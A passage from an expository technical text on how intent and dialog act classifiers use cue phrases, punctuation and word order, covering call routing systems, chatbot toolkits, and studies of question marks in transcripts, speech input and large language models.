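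The program selected 1,029 cues. Samuel and colleagues considered 169 useful, including "thanks", "but" and "what time". Another 690 were longer strings that contained a useful cue, such as "but the". The researchers called the remaining 170 undesirable, giving "a", "be", "had", "in the" and "to" as examples. A filter deleted any cue that contained a shorter one with equal or lower entropy. This removed 218 of the longer strings but none of the 170 undesirable cues.

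The cues then went into a learning algorithm that builds an ordered list of rules. At each step, it picks the rule that would correct the most training labels, minus those it would make wrong, and applies it to the whole corpus. The algorithm could also use punctuation, the number of words, a change of speaker and the preceding dialog act. In one run, the first rule labelled everything "suggest", and the fourth relabelled an opening utterance of fewer than four words as a greeting. The fourth rule works when people are arranging meetings, but in the invented shop it would also label a customer's opening "Cancel my order" as a greeting.

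The system labelled 41.2 per cent of new utterances correctly without using any word strings. It reached 61.7 per cent with lists of cue phrases from earlier research, 69.2 with every string of up to three words, and 71.2 with the selected cues after filtering and some grouping of related words. In a separate comparison it averaged 75.1 per cent, against 74.7 for the best earlier system. There is no sign in these scores that the undesirable cues did harm, but the test utterances came from the same kind of conversation as the training data, so a habit of speech that linked "to" with one act would have appeared in both.

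### Call routing

Telephone companies had a more commercial reason to classify utterances, because callers disliked touch-tone menus. AT&T operators began calls by asking "How may I help you?", and researchers wanted a machine to route each call based on the answer. Gorin, Riccardi and Wright (1999) describe the aim in *How May I Help You?* as a machine that acts on what people actually say, rather than what one would like them to say.

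Gorin (1996), in *Processing of Semantic Information in Fluently Spoken Language*, explains how the system found the parts of an answer that matter. The researchers had recorded more than 10,000 exchanges, in which most callers wanted one of 15 services. The algorithm searched for fragments of up to four words that tend to occur together and have high salience:

S(f) = Σ P(c|f) · log₂( P(c|f) / P(c) )

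P(c) is the share of all calls that ask for service c, and P(c|f) is its share among calls that contain fragment f. A fragment that leaves the shares unchanged has a salience of zero. Salience is a better test than low entropy because it measures how much a fragment changes the shares. Suppose 80 per cent of all calls are about billing and 20 per cent about area codes, but these shares are reversed among calls that contain a certain phrase. The entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases, so the phrase would fail the criterion of Samuel and colleagues, although its salience is 1.2 bits.

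| Fragment | Share of calls with its commonest call type | Call type |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to" | 0.18 | none |
| "could you tell me" | 0.37 | none |
| "long distance" | 0.55 | billing credit, weakly |
| "made a long distance" | 0.93 | billing credit |
| "I just made a" | 0.93 | billing credit |
| "a wrong number" | 0.98 | billing credit |

Callers use the polite openings for all sorts of requests, so these openings indicate no particular service, and nobody had to put them on a list of words to ignore. But "I just made a" is nearly as good a sign of a billing credit as "a wrong number", even though it mentions neither a mistake nor money, because people who want their money back tend to begin with what happened. If AT&T had added another service that callers introduced with a story, the fragment would have misrouted those callers.

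The system kept the salient fragments, with their function words and word order, and ignored the rest of the utterance. To detect requests for billing credit, it started with "wrong", which occurred in 48 per cent of them. It then added words before and after "wrong", and similar patterns around "dialed", "credit" and a few others. Together the patterns covered 64 per cent of the requests, and 95 per cent of the calls they matched were about credits. The system missed a caller who said "I'm going to blame this one on my wife I misread her handwriting". It also mistakenly matched a caller who had a number and didn't know whether it was a wrong one.

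Relying on fragments made sense because machines recognised speech so badly. In *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*, by Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues, the recogniser got only 50 to 53 per cent of the words right, on utterances that averaged 19 words. A method that needed the whole sentence would rarely have had a correct one to work with. The clearest figures for routing accuracy come from a comparison by a rival group at Bell Labs. With human transcripts, a 1997 version of the AT&T system classified 84 per cent of calls correctly when it rejected 10 per cent, and 94 per cent when it rejected 40. With speech recognition, it classified 78 per cent correctly when it rejected 12 per cent, and 83 per cent when it rejected 40.

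The rival group discarded much more of the surface form. In *Vector-based Natural Language Call Routing*, Chu-Carroll and Carpenter (1999) trained a router on 3,753 bank calls that operators had sent to 23 departments. The program first reduces each word to its root, so "going", "went" and "gone" become "go". It deletes hesitations such as "uh" and replaces more than 1,200 stop words, which include common words such as "the" and "for", greetings and names, with a placeholder. It then takes single words, pairs and triples from what remains. The placeholder prevents "check on an account" from becoming the pair "check account", which would suggest a checking account.

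The router reduces "I am calling to apply for a new car loan" to the words "call", "apply", "new", "car" and "loan", the pairs "new car" and "car loan", and the triple "new car loan". It adds up the vectors of these 8 terms and compares the result with a vector for each department. Consumer Lending gets a confidence of 0.91, and the next-highest department gets 0.07. If several departments score above 0.2, the router asks the caller a question, and if none does, it passes the call to a person.

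Like the intent classifiers in the first section, the router weights each term by its rarity, but it counts departments where they count utterances:

IDF(t) = log₂( n / d(t) )

where n is 23 and d(t) is the number of departments whose calls contain the term. A term that occurs in calls to only one department has a weight of 4.52, and a term that occurs in calls to all of them has a weight of 0. Unlike ordinary TF-IDF, this weighting takes the labels into account, so a polite question form that callers used with every department would drop out even if it weren't on the stop list.

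Given human transcripts, the router sent 84.2 per cent of 389 test calls to the right department and 5.6 per cent to a wrong one, and left 10.2 per cent to an operator. With speech recognition, the estimates were 80.8, 9.9 and 9.3 per cent. The bank's operators seem to have misrouted 5 to 10 per cent of calls or more, so the router compares well with them. It is harder to compare with AT&T's system. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter point out that AT&T's callers used a more open-ended vocabulary, including city names, and more often asked for several services at once, although the system had fewer destinations.

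A router only has to identify the subject of a call, so it can ignore how the sentence is phrased. After the same processing, "Can you cancel my order?" and "You cancelled my order?" would both become "cancel" and "order". If one department handles orders, both customers reach the right person, who then finds out what they want. A chatbot that cancels orders by itself has nobody to correct it if it mistakes the second question for a request.

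### Intent toolkits and their users

By the late 2010s, toolkits such as Rasa and Snips NLU let a developer build an intent classifier by naming each intent and writing some example utterances, without thousands of recorded calls. This made chatbots much cheaper to build, but it also removed the variety in phrasing that had protected the telephone routers. Real callers to AT&T used "Could you tell me" for all kinds of requests, so the phrase didn't mislead the router, but a developer who writes all the examples alone can easily use it for only one intent.

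*Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) gives a first-hand account of Snips NLU from a team that built a chatbot for small talk. The team entered it in a competition in which owners of Amazon's Alexa devices talked to university chatbots and rated them. Neural language models wrote most of the replies. The team used intents only for situations that the models handled badly, such as requests that arose from the competition's rules, and wanted a classifier that they could retrain quickly.

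Snips NLU first compares the utterance with regular expressions (text patterns) built from the training examples. If none match, logistic regression chooses the intent from TF-IDF weights and co-occurrence features, which record that two words appear in the same utterance. These features let a linear classifier give "cancel" and "order" together a weight that neither word has alone. Cho and colleagues found it very easy to add examples and intents, but they call the model brittle because its result could change with seemingly irrelevant features, "such as the presence of certain punctuation".

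They give no example or measurement, and they don't say which stage was responsible. Either could be, since an extra punctuation mark might prevent an exact match and send the utterance to the second stage, or change the features used there. Alexa's speech recogniser returned words without punctuation, so Viola used a separate model to insert it, because the neural models had learned from punctuated text and did badly without it. If Snips received that model's output, the intent it assigned could depend on where the model had placed a question mark.

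Users of Rasa described similar problems in the toolkit's forum, though these are individual reports and people post about failures more often than successes. In *Spaces between question mark not recognized Rasa X*, a user had trained a bot on questions with a space before the question mark. When someone typed the same question without the space, the bot no longer recognised the intent. The person who replied blamed the tokeniser, which probably split the text at spaces. "My order ?" would then give three tokens, but "my order?" would give only "my" and "order?". The classifier would therefore fail to recognise both the question mark and the last word, which is often the most important one.

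In *DIETClassifier overfitting to individual words*, a developer had written 40 examples for an intent about whether customers have to register, and 12 of them contained "need". After training, the classifier assigned the single word "need" to this intent with a confidence of 0.94, compared with 0.62 after half as much training. A reply called this typical, because if a word doesn't appear in many intents, the training data gives the classifier no evidence against treating it as a sign of the one where it does appear. This agrees with the arithmetic of the previous section, but the developer had also found words that occurred about equally often in two intents, and the classifier was still very confident of one of them. Counts alone wouldn't produce that, although the other words in those examples might.

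A third user asked in *Does punctuation affect the model?* whether to strip punctuation, after seeing a few cases in which it seemed to change the prediction. Someone replied that it depends on the tokeniser and advised running a comparison first, because "There's a bear!" and "There's a bear?" probably call for different intents. Another user had a tokeniser that treated punctuation marks as tokens, but found none in the saved file of the component that counts words. A developer can see question marks in the training examples and in the tokeniser's output, and still have a classifier that never receives them.

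### Why form and intent come apart

Sentences come in only a few grammatical types, mainly statements, questions and commands, and people use each type for many purposes. These four pairs are invented.

| First utterance | Second utterance | What the customers want |
|---|---|---|
| "Change my delivery address." | "Could you change my delivery address?" | the same thing |
| "Please send me a new kettle." | "The kettle arrived with a cracked lid." | probably the same thing |
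| "Where is my parcel?" | "I was wondering where my parcel is." | the same thing |
| "Can you deliver on Saturdays?" | "Can you deliver it on Saturday?" | different things |

Taken literally, "Could you change my delivery address?" asks about an ability, and "yes" would be a complete answer. By convention it is a request, and most customers would find it more polite than the command. Linguists call this an indirect request. The question form here tells the shop something about the customer's manners and nothing about the intent. (Chu-Carroll and Carpenter also use the term "indirect request", but for long-winded descriptions of what a caller wants. These made up 6.2 per cent of their calls, which is therefore not an estimate of how often people phrase requests as questions.)

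The customer who reports a cracked lid is implying a request and leaves the shop to work out what it is. AT&T's callers often did the same. Gorin gives "I dialed the wrong number" as a typical way to ask for a credit, and "I can't understand my phone bill" as a reason to transfer the caller to the business office. The salient fragments could handle many of these statements because the researchers had thousands of calls labelled with the service that the caller needed. A developer who writes examples for a "replace item" intent may think only of sentences with "replace" in them. Even a perfect classifier can't be sure that the customer wants a new kettle, since they might prefer a refund, so it is sensible to ask, as the bank's router did when two departments were plausible.

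"I was wondering where my parcel is" is grammatically a statement and normally ends in a full stop. The naive Bayes classifier from the previous section would classify it as a cancellation because it has no question mark. The corpus of theatre bookings contained the reverse case, questions that differ from statements only in their final punctuation mark.

The two messages in the last pair have nearly the same form but different intents. The first customer asks which days the shop delivers, and the second wants to set a date for a particular parcel. The difference lies in "it" and in the "s" of "Saturdays". The bank router would remove both, because it reduces plurals to their roots and discards function words. Discarding form therefore solves the problem in the first pair, but it would leave the router unable to tell the messages in the last pair apart.

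### Frequent phrases in recorded dialogues

In *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for such cues in MultiWOZ, a large and widely used collection of dialogues, written by many people, on subjects such as hotels, restaurants and trains. Their systems had to write the next reply and fill in the right entities from a database, such as the name of a restaurant, rather than classify intents.

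The researchers trained each system twice, once on the full dialogue and once on a version that contained only frequent phrases. "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" might shrink to "I need to". SimpleTOD, a system built on the language model GPT-2, had an entity F1 score of 35.8 with the full text and 34.3 with the frequent phrases. GLMP, an older type of network, scored 33.8 and 32.7. The quality of the replies hardly changed either. By the researchers' count, 87 per cent of the frequent phrases carried little meaning.

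They conclude that the systems exploit the phrases instead of understanding the user, but the comparison shows only that a system can do almost as well with the phrases alone. A system that has the full text may still use the rest of it. The comparison also lacks a control with an empty input. The ten most frequent entities account for about 64 per cent of all occurrences in the replies, so a system could score quite well by learning which answers are common, whatever the user said.

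Changing the test gives better evidence. Yang and colleagues used software to reword the users' turns, delete words from them or insert sentences, and SimpleTOD's score fell from 35.8 to between 11 and 15. They also split MultiWOZ differently, so that the share of three-word phrases common to training and test data fell from 83 to 51 per cent. SimpleTOD scored 15.6 when trained and tested on the new split.

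Their repair has two parts. The first changes how BERT, which chooses the entities, represents the text. For each dialogue i they make a second version without the suspicious phrases, so that "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" is paired with "find a moderately priced hotel". BERT turns the two versions into vectors zᵢ and zᵢ⁺, and training minimises the average of

−log( e^(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ⁺)/τ) )

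where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the dialogues in a batch. The loss is small when a dialogue is close to its own shortened version and far from the shortened versions of the others, so "I need to" should stop affecting the vector. To pick the phrases, the researchers tried raw frequency, mutual information with the entities, and a measure of how much the distribution of entities differs between dialogues with and without the phrase. The third worked best.

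The second part, adversarial filtering, removes easy training examples. In each round, 100 simple classifiers each train on a random 30 per cent of the data and predict labels for the rest. The filter removes examples that they classify correctly at least three quarters of the time, and stops when a round removes fewer than 500. The table gives F1 scores for entities.

| Test data | SimpleTOD | Yang and colleagues' system, no repair | With both parts of the repair |
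|---|---|---|---|
| original | 35.8 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| words paraphrased | 11.2 | 11.3 | 29.9 |
| words deleted | 12.0 | 12.7 | 29.3 |
| sentences paraphrased | 14.4 | 15.0 | 29.2 |
| sentences inserted | 15.4 | 16.5 | 28.7 |
| new division, fewer shared phrases | 15.6 | 15.8 | 29.8 |

The repair lowers the score on the original test by almost 6 points and raises the scores on the others by between 12 and 19. The repaired system probably learned something more general than robustness to the edits, because it gained 14 points on the new division, which involves no edits, and did better on a different collection of dialogues, with 23.8 against 13.6. Gains on the edited tests alone would not show this, since the software edited only the users' turns and a system could become robust to the edits by relying less on those turns and more on the preceding replies.

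Yang and colleagues' method works much like the stop list in the bank's router, but instead of deleting frequent words from the input, it trains the model to represent the text as if those words weren't there. This carries the same risk for an intent classifier. Their list of frequent phrases made up mostly of function words includes "I don't care" and "That is all". Neither phrase helps a system choose a restaurant from a database, but a customer who says "I don't care" to a booking system means that any price will do, and one who says "That is all" has finished.

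## What do classifiers learn from punctuation?

A question mark is harder to dismiss as a spurious cue than a phrase such as "I need to", because it is sometimes the only sign that a sentence is a question. A classifier of dialog acts should use it to find questions, even though its link with an intent such as "order status" is spurious. Most of the measurements concern dialog acts or chatbot replies, where a question mark is usually good evidence. They show how models treat the mark and what happens when it is misleading or missing.

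### Question marks in meeting transcripts

Żelasko, Pappagari and Dehak (2021), in *What Helps Transformers Recognize Conversational Structure?*, trained models on transcripts of 75 meetings at a computer science institute. The five dialog act labels were statement, question, backchannel (a listener's "uh-huh"), disruption (an utterance that breaks off) and floor-grabber (a word or two to get or keep the turn). The model received each transcript as an unbroken run of words, so it had to find where each dialog act ended as well as label it. It did both by tagging each word with either "inside" or the name of the dialog act that ended there. The best model was a version of XLNet, a pretrained transformer, that carried information from one stretch of a long transcript to the next.

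The table shows the number of segments (stretches of speech with a single dialog act) in the test meetings for each combination of label and final punctuation mark. The figure in brackets is the percentage of those segments that the model got wrong.

| Dialog act | Full stop | Exclamation mark | Question mark | No mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 10 (20.0) | 0 | 1,231 (8.9) | 0 |
| Statement | 9,445 (14.5) | 79 (8.9) | 51 (60.8) | 2 (100) |
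| Backchannel | 2,120 (18.4) | 4 (50.0) | 0 | 28 (60.7) |
| Disruption | 115 (93.9) | 2 (100) | 6 (100) | 2,216 (43.1) |
| Floor-grabber | 257 (75.5) | 0 | 0 | 1,152 (49.7) |

Of the 1,241 questions, 1,231 end in a question mark, and only 57 other segments do. The odds ratio is about 33,000, compared with 16 in the invented shop. Using a final "?" to identify questions would misclassify 67 of nearly 17,000 segments.

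The model was wrong much more often when the final punctuation mark did not match the label. It misclassified 8.9 per cent of questions with a question mark and 14.5 per cent of statements with a full stop, but 60.8 per cent (31 of 51) of statements with a question mark. Similarly, the error rate for disruptions, which usually have no final mark, rose from 43.1 to 93.9 per cent when they ended in a full stop.

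The model may well have labelled the 31 statements as questions, but the counts don't prove it, because a segment also counts as an error if the model puts one of its boundaries in the wrong place. Żelasko and colleagues found that for questions ending in "?", the model consistently got the end right and any errors were at the beginning. If the 51 statements had boundary errors about as often as other segments, those errors would account for perhaps 9 to 15 of the 61 percentage points, and most of the rest would be wrong labels.

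Some of these labels are probably debatable too. A transcriber may have typed a question mark because the speaker's voice rose, while the person who assigned the dialog act heard a statement. Annotators of this corpus agreed on only about 80 per cent of the labels, even with just five to choose from.

The model also correctly classified 8 of the 10 questions that had no question mark, so it can evidently recognise some questions from their wording. Ten questions are too few to tell whether it is less reliable without the question mark, since one error changes the accuracy by 10 percentage points.

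If the people who punctuated a transcript were listening to the recording, a "?" means that someone had already taken the words as a question, which is very close to the label the model has to predict. A live system doesn't have punctuation added by a human listener.

### Training without punctuation

Żelasko and colleagues also trained the models on lower-case text without punctuation, and did the same for Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations labelled with 42 types of dialog act. The segmentation error is the percentage of segments with wrong boundaries. The dialog act error is the percentage with wrong boundaries or a wrong label.

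| Corpus and text | Segmentation error | Dialog act error |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings, with punctuation and capitals | 14.2 | 22.3 |
| Meetings, without | 32.9 | 43.6 |
| Telephone calls, with punctuation and capitals | 8.4 | 30.2 |
| Telephone calls, without | 17.5 | 37.5 |

On the meetings, the dialog act error nearly doubled without punctuation. Even an older recurrent network that saw one speaker's turn at a time had a lower error rate with punctuation (27.9 per cent) than the best transformer had without it.

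Question marks do not account for all of this, because capitals were removed at the same time, and a capital letter often shows where a new segment begins. Commas and full stops also mark boundaries. In the telephone calls, "uninterpretable" segments are often false starts and unfinished phrases. The model got 6.8 per cent of their boundaries wrong with punctuation and 42.9 per cent without, because it tended to merge them with the neighbouring segment.

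Most of the extra errors are in fact about boundaries. Subtracting the segmentation error from the dialog act error gives a rough figure for segments with the right boundaries and the wrong label. For the meetings this is 8.1 points with punctuation and 10.7 without, so about 19 of the 21 additional points come from segmentation. Among segments with the right boundaries, roughly 9.5 per cent had the wrong label with punctuation and 16 per cent without. For the telephone calls, the two figures are almost the same, at about 24 per cent. (These are approximations, because the error rates also count surplus segments, and the segments with correct boundaries differ between the two conditions.)

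A chatbot usually receives one typed message at a time and doesn't have to work out where it starts and ends, so the labelling figures are more relevant to it than the doubling. Based on those figures, punctuation seems to help with some labels, mainly when the words alone don't make the label clear.

The comparison measures how much useful information punctuation and capitals add. Each model was trained on the kind of text it would see, so the lower-case model could learn to get from the words what the other got from the marks. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how a model trained with punctuation behaves when the punctuation disappears. This would happen if the shop trained its classifier on typed messages and then switched on voice input, and the classifier would have had no chance to adapt.

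*Nightmare at test time* (2018) examines how punctuation affects parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical relations between words. It reports that removing punctuation from newspaper text increased one neural parser's errors by two-thirds. Older, non-neural parsers had smaller relative increases. On informal web text with unusual punctuation, a neural parser trained without punctuation did better than the others.

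### Speech without question marks

Voice input causes this change whenever the speech recogniser returns words without punctuation. Speakers can mark a question by raising their voice at the end, but many recognisers don't convert that into a question mark. A chatbot trained on written text then gets questions in a form that was rare in its training data.

In *Mitigating the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors on Chatbot Using Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on lower-cased film dialogue to write a reply to each line. It answered "How old are you?" with "Thirty-five." When the same question had no question mark, it answered "Very strange."

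A reader needs only the words "how old are you" to recognize the question in the second input. The network had probably almost never seen the phrase without a question mark. Its design may also have made it more sensitive to the question mark, because it read the input one token at a time and passed only its final state to the part that writes the reply. The question mark was the last token to affect that state.

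To repair this, Chen and colleagues added a second reading network (an encoder) for the output of the speech recogniser. They made the recordings by running the film dialogue through a speech synthesiser, then through a recogniser that returned no punctuation. For each line they had the final state c_o of the original encoder on the written text, and the final state c_a of the new one on the recognised text. Training minimised

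L = ‖c_o − c_a‖²

that is, the squared distance between the two. With the second encoder, the chatbot answered "How old are you" with "Thirty-five." (It gave its age as twenty-five when the question mark was there, so the two versions still didn't have quite the same effect.)

They then compared each system's replies to recognised speech with the original network's replies to the written text. The overlap in wording, on the BLEU scale from 0 to 1, was 0.126 for the original network and 0.275 for the best version with two encoders. But misheard words also affect these scores, and the "How old are you" pair comes from a selection of cases where the new system did well. These results therefore don't show how often a missing question mark alone would spoil a reply.

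In *Dialogue Systems Can Generate Appropriate Responses without the Use of Question Marks?*, Mizumoto, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023) measured that directly in Japanese. They took 100 user questions from each of three collections: transcripts of casual conversations, spoken conversations with a chatbot, and typed conversations about emotional events. They kept the three utterances before each question and made three versions of it, ending in a question mark, a full stop or nothing. Four systems replied to every version: a transformer that had won a dialogue competition in 2020, two in-house language models with about 40 and 80 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

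Three native speakers judged only whether each reply answered the question, without knowing which system or punctuation had produced it. The researchers counted a reply as good if at least two judges agreed that it did. Averaged over the four systems, removing the question mark reduced the share of good replies from 94 to about 75 per cent in the casual conversations, from 97 to 80 in the spoken chatbot conversations, and from 99 to 94 in the typed ones. Replacing the question mark with a full stop reduced the share by about 3 points more than removing it did.

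Mizumoto and colleagues summarise the benefit of the question mark as 20 to 30 per cent. That range fits the 2020 transformer on the two spoken collections, where the model lost 32 and 24 points without the mark, but it is too high for the larger models. The 80-billion-parameter model lost 12 points on the casual conversations, 16 on the chatbot conversations and 2 on the typed ones.

The most informative result concerns the Japanese particle "ka", which marks a sentence as a question. Only 66 utterances in the chatbot collection ended in a question mark, so the researchers made 34 more by deleting the particle from existing ones. The 34 resulting pairs had the same context and differed only in the particle. The figures are percentages of good replies.

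| System | With "ka", with "?" | With "ka", no mark | Without "ka", with "?" | Without "ka", no mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 transformer | 97 | 94 | 100 | 41 |
| 40 billion parameters | 97 | 94 | 97 | 44 |
| 80 billion parameters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 76 |

The question mark is nearly unnecessary when the particle is present, and the problem arises when both are missing. The constructed utterances also account for most of the failures in the chatbot collection, where GPT-3.5 gave 9 bad replies when the question mark was missing, 8 of them to utterances that had lost the particle as well.

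When both signs are missing, even a human reader may be unable to recognise the question. In one example, the chatbot says it took a sad friend out for a change of mood, and the user's reply could mean either "Your friend cheered up" or "Did your friend cheer up?" Two systems replied that this was good to hear, which makes sense if the user was making a statement. The two larger models answered it as a question, presumably because they inferred from the conversation that the user couldn't know how the friend was. These systems had to guess what the user meant, unlike the 2017 chatbot, which ignored information in the words.

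English question words and word order often mark a question, as "ka" does in Japanese. A shop's chatbot shouldn't need a question mark to recognize "where is my parcel" as a question, but it does need one, or the customer's intonation, to distinguish "You cancelled my order?" from the same words as a complaint.

### Stripping punctuation

The obvious fix is to delete all punctuation from both the training data and the messages the classifier receives. The question mark can then no longer influence the label.

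For the naive Bayes classifier with 40 training utterances, this leaves only the word "cancel". The probability of "cancel order" rises from 0.51 to 0.87 for "Can you cancel my order?" and falls from 0.74 to 0.31 for "where is my parcel". Both now get the right label. For "Could you call off my order?", the probability rises from 0.07 to 0.31, but the label is still wrong because removing a misleading cue doesn't teach the classifier that "call off" means "cancel".

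The developer may still conclude that stripping punctuation was a bad idea. In the training data, the question mark predicted the intent better than "cancel" did, so accuracy would probably fall on test utterances written with the same habits. The benefit would show only on messages from people with other habits.

Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) found in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* that deleting all punctuation from test film reviews lowered BERT's accuracy from 83.8 to 81.2 per cent. When they trained the model further on reviews without punctuation, it reached 84.7 per cent, compared with 85.3 for a model that had the same additional training with punctuation. So most of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test data. Film reviews are an easy case, though, since a favourable review is usually recognisable without its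 punctuation. A classifier that has to tell a complaint from a request for information could lose more.

Stripping punctuation can also protect a classifier. Formento and colleagues studied programs that insert marks such as hyphens and apostrophes into words to mislead classifiers. Accuracy fell steeply across several tasks and models. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from over 80% to below 50% on the altered texts, which human readers still understood. This is probably because a mark in the middle of a word makes the tokeniser split it into fragments whose vectors have little to do with the word. Unlike a question mark used as a cue, the inserted mark hides evidence instead of supplying it. These results are also a worst case, since the program tries out changes and keeps the most damaging ones, whereas a customer's typing errors are accidental.

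A developer can remove only some punctuation. In the same experiments, removing only the marks inside words lowered the score by 1.2 points. Keeping hyphens and apostrophes avoided that loss but left the classifier vulnerable to those two marks. For a chatbot, it might make sense to remove marks inside words and keep the final question mark, provided that the training data contain each intent both with and without one.

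Keeping the punctuation doesn't guarantee that a model uses it sensibly. *Let's Eat Grandma* (2021) reports that the leading sentence-representation models of the time did not distinguish between sentences with and without punctuation. Punctuation had a strong effect in the meeting transcripts, by contrast, where the models were trained on labels that correlated closely with the marks. Even if a question mark barely changes a general-purpose sentence vector, a classifier can learn to rely on that small difference if it predicts the label.

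### Restoring punctuation

With speech, the developer can also have a second program add punctuation to the recogniser's output, as the team behind Viola did. *PersianPunc* (2026) compares two ways to do this for Persian. ParsBERT, a Persian version of BERT trained for the task, had an average F1 score of 91.3 per cent across the punctuation marks, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 86.0 per cent. ParsBERT restored the punctuation exactly in 61.8 per cent of the texts and GPT-4o in 50.1 per cent.

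In about 5 per cent of the samples, GPT-4o also changed the words, although it was told to add only punctuation. It removed words it treated as unnecessary, replaced informal words with formal ones and corrected apparent mistakes. These changes could be worse for an intent classifier than a missing question mark, since deleting "don't" from "Please don't cancel my order" reverses the request.

A program given only the recognised words can restore a question mark only where those words suggest a question. This should help a system like the one Chen and colleagues started with, which needed "How old are you" to look the way it did in training. It can't help much with "You cancelled my order", because only the customer's voice showed whether this was a question or a complaint. Mizumoto and colleagues therefore recommend that dialogue systems use the sound itself, or even facial expressions.

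Restoring punctuation also restores the spurious cue. If the shop's classifier has learned to associate question marks with "order status", a program that correctly adds a question mark to "can you cancel my order" makes the classifier more likely to mislabel the message as "order status".

### Punctuation in large language models

Many newer chatbots use a large language model, which can classify a user's intent from instructions and a few examples in its prompt. The developer then chooses much of the punctuation in the model's input, and small choices can matter a great deal.

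*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports accuracy on question-answering benchmarks with 30 different characters in the prompt, for models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In one set of results, accuracy was 35.0 per cent with a question mark and 74.9 per cent with an exclamation mark. In another, it was 65.0 per cent with a question mark and between 79 and 81.5 per cent with every other character. But in a third, it was between 77.6 and 82.6 per cent with all the characters, and the question mark was one of the best.

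This problem differs from the one in the shop's data, because each accuracy figure comes from using the same character throughout, so the model can't use the character to tell which answer is correct. The character seems to disrupt how the model handles the prompt, and the effect varies with the combination of model and benchmark. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring, if the character changes how the model words its answer and the scoring program expects a fixed form.

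Punctuation marks can also matter as places where a model stores information. In most language models, the vector of a full stop can draw on everything that came before it. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested how much of the preceding text they could reconstruct from the vectors of one token. They trained a copy of each model to do this, and scored token i by

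C_i = −log P(w₁, …, w_{i−1} | e_i)

where w₁ to w_{i−1} are the preceding tokens and e_i is a combination of the vectors for token i from all the layers. A low score means that the vectors contain a lot of the context. Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in models of the OPT, Phi and Llama families, and nouns had some of the highest.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted punctuation from two benchmarks and tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text on other subjects. They take this as a sign that the models store important context in the punctuation marks. The drop is weaker evidence than the reconstruction test, because text without punctuation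 is also unfamiliar and sometimes ambiguous, which alone could lower accuracy.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed the vectors inside the model rather than the text. They trained three models on small reasoning problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", each answered with true, false or unknown. They then set the vectors of the full stops and question mark to zero, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, the marks were necessary at that layer. They also tested whether the marks were sufficient, by setting all the other vectors to zero and checking that accuracy stayed high.

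In the small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient in 5 of the 12 layers. At those layers, the model could answer from the punctuation alone, without the words. The same was true of 1 of the 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in a Gemma model. Dependence on punctuation therefore varies widely between models, and it would be wrong to generalise from GPT-2 to the much larger models companies use today.

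In another experiment, Chauhan and colleagues took the vector of the full stop after "Ben is purple", used it to replace the one after "Dave is nice" in a different problem, and asked whether Ben was purple. At the fourth layer of the DeepSeek model, the answer followed the transplanted vector in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent at most other layers. The full stop evidently contained some information from the sentence before it. In Gemma, the same replacement had almost no effect.

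The question mark comes last in these problems. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token can use information from the whole text. GPT-2 may therefore have gathered the answer at the question mark only because it came last, and any other final token might have worked as well.

If a classifier gets worse when question marks are deleted, it may have used the mark as evidence of a question, or it may have needed some token at the end. Replacing the mark with a full stop helps to separate these explanations because it keeps a token in that position. In the Japanese experiment, the four systems did slightly worse with a full stop than with no mark at all, so they were responding to the question mark as a sign of a question.

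## Do classifiers use word order too little or too much?

Word order can't be removed from an utterance the way a question mark can, and it sometimes changes what the customer is asking for. "I want to cancel, not return" and "I want to return, not cancel" contain the same six words but make different requests. Some classifiers can't tell such sentences apart, and others could but rarely do. Classifiers can also rely on word order too much, treating a sequence of word types, such as adverb, verb, noun, as a sign of a sentence's topic and misclassifying sentences on other topics that have the same sequence.

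### Why averaging loses the order

Let v₁ to v_L be the vectors of the L words in an utterance, and let π be any reordering of the positions 1 to L. The averaged embedding of the reordered utterance is

(1/L) Σᵢ v_π(i) = (1/L) Σᵢ vᵢ

because both sums contain the same terms. In a banking chatbot, "move money from savings to checking" and "move money from checking to savings" therefore get the same vector. Any classifier that receives only this vector, however complex, must give both messages the same label with the same confidence.

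Ignoring word order may do no harm at first for the two transfer requests, since both have the intent "transfer money". The mistake would come later, when the system decides which account to debit. But for "I want to cancel, not return", a classifier that ignores word order can't tell which intent is meant. If the training data contained this sentence and "I want to return, not cancel" equally often, the best the classifier could do on either is to give each intent a probability of 0.5.

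A common fix is to add n-grams, sequences of n neighbouring words, as extra features. The word pairs (bigrams) in the first transfer include "from savings" and "to checking", while those in the second include "from checking" and "to savings". The drawback is sparse data, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million different pairs and 40 training utterances contain very few of them.

*Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that needs less computation, called hierarchical pooling. It averages the vectors within each window of n neighbouring words, then takes the largest value across all windows for each position in the vector. The method still loses the order of words within a window, and it would give a sentence written backwards the same vector as the original. But it would normally give the two transfers different vectors, because "from" shares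 a window with a different account in each.

BERT and RoBERTa process all tokens at once, so they add a position embedding pᵢ to the vector of the token at position i:

xᵢ = vᵢ + pᵢ

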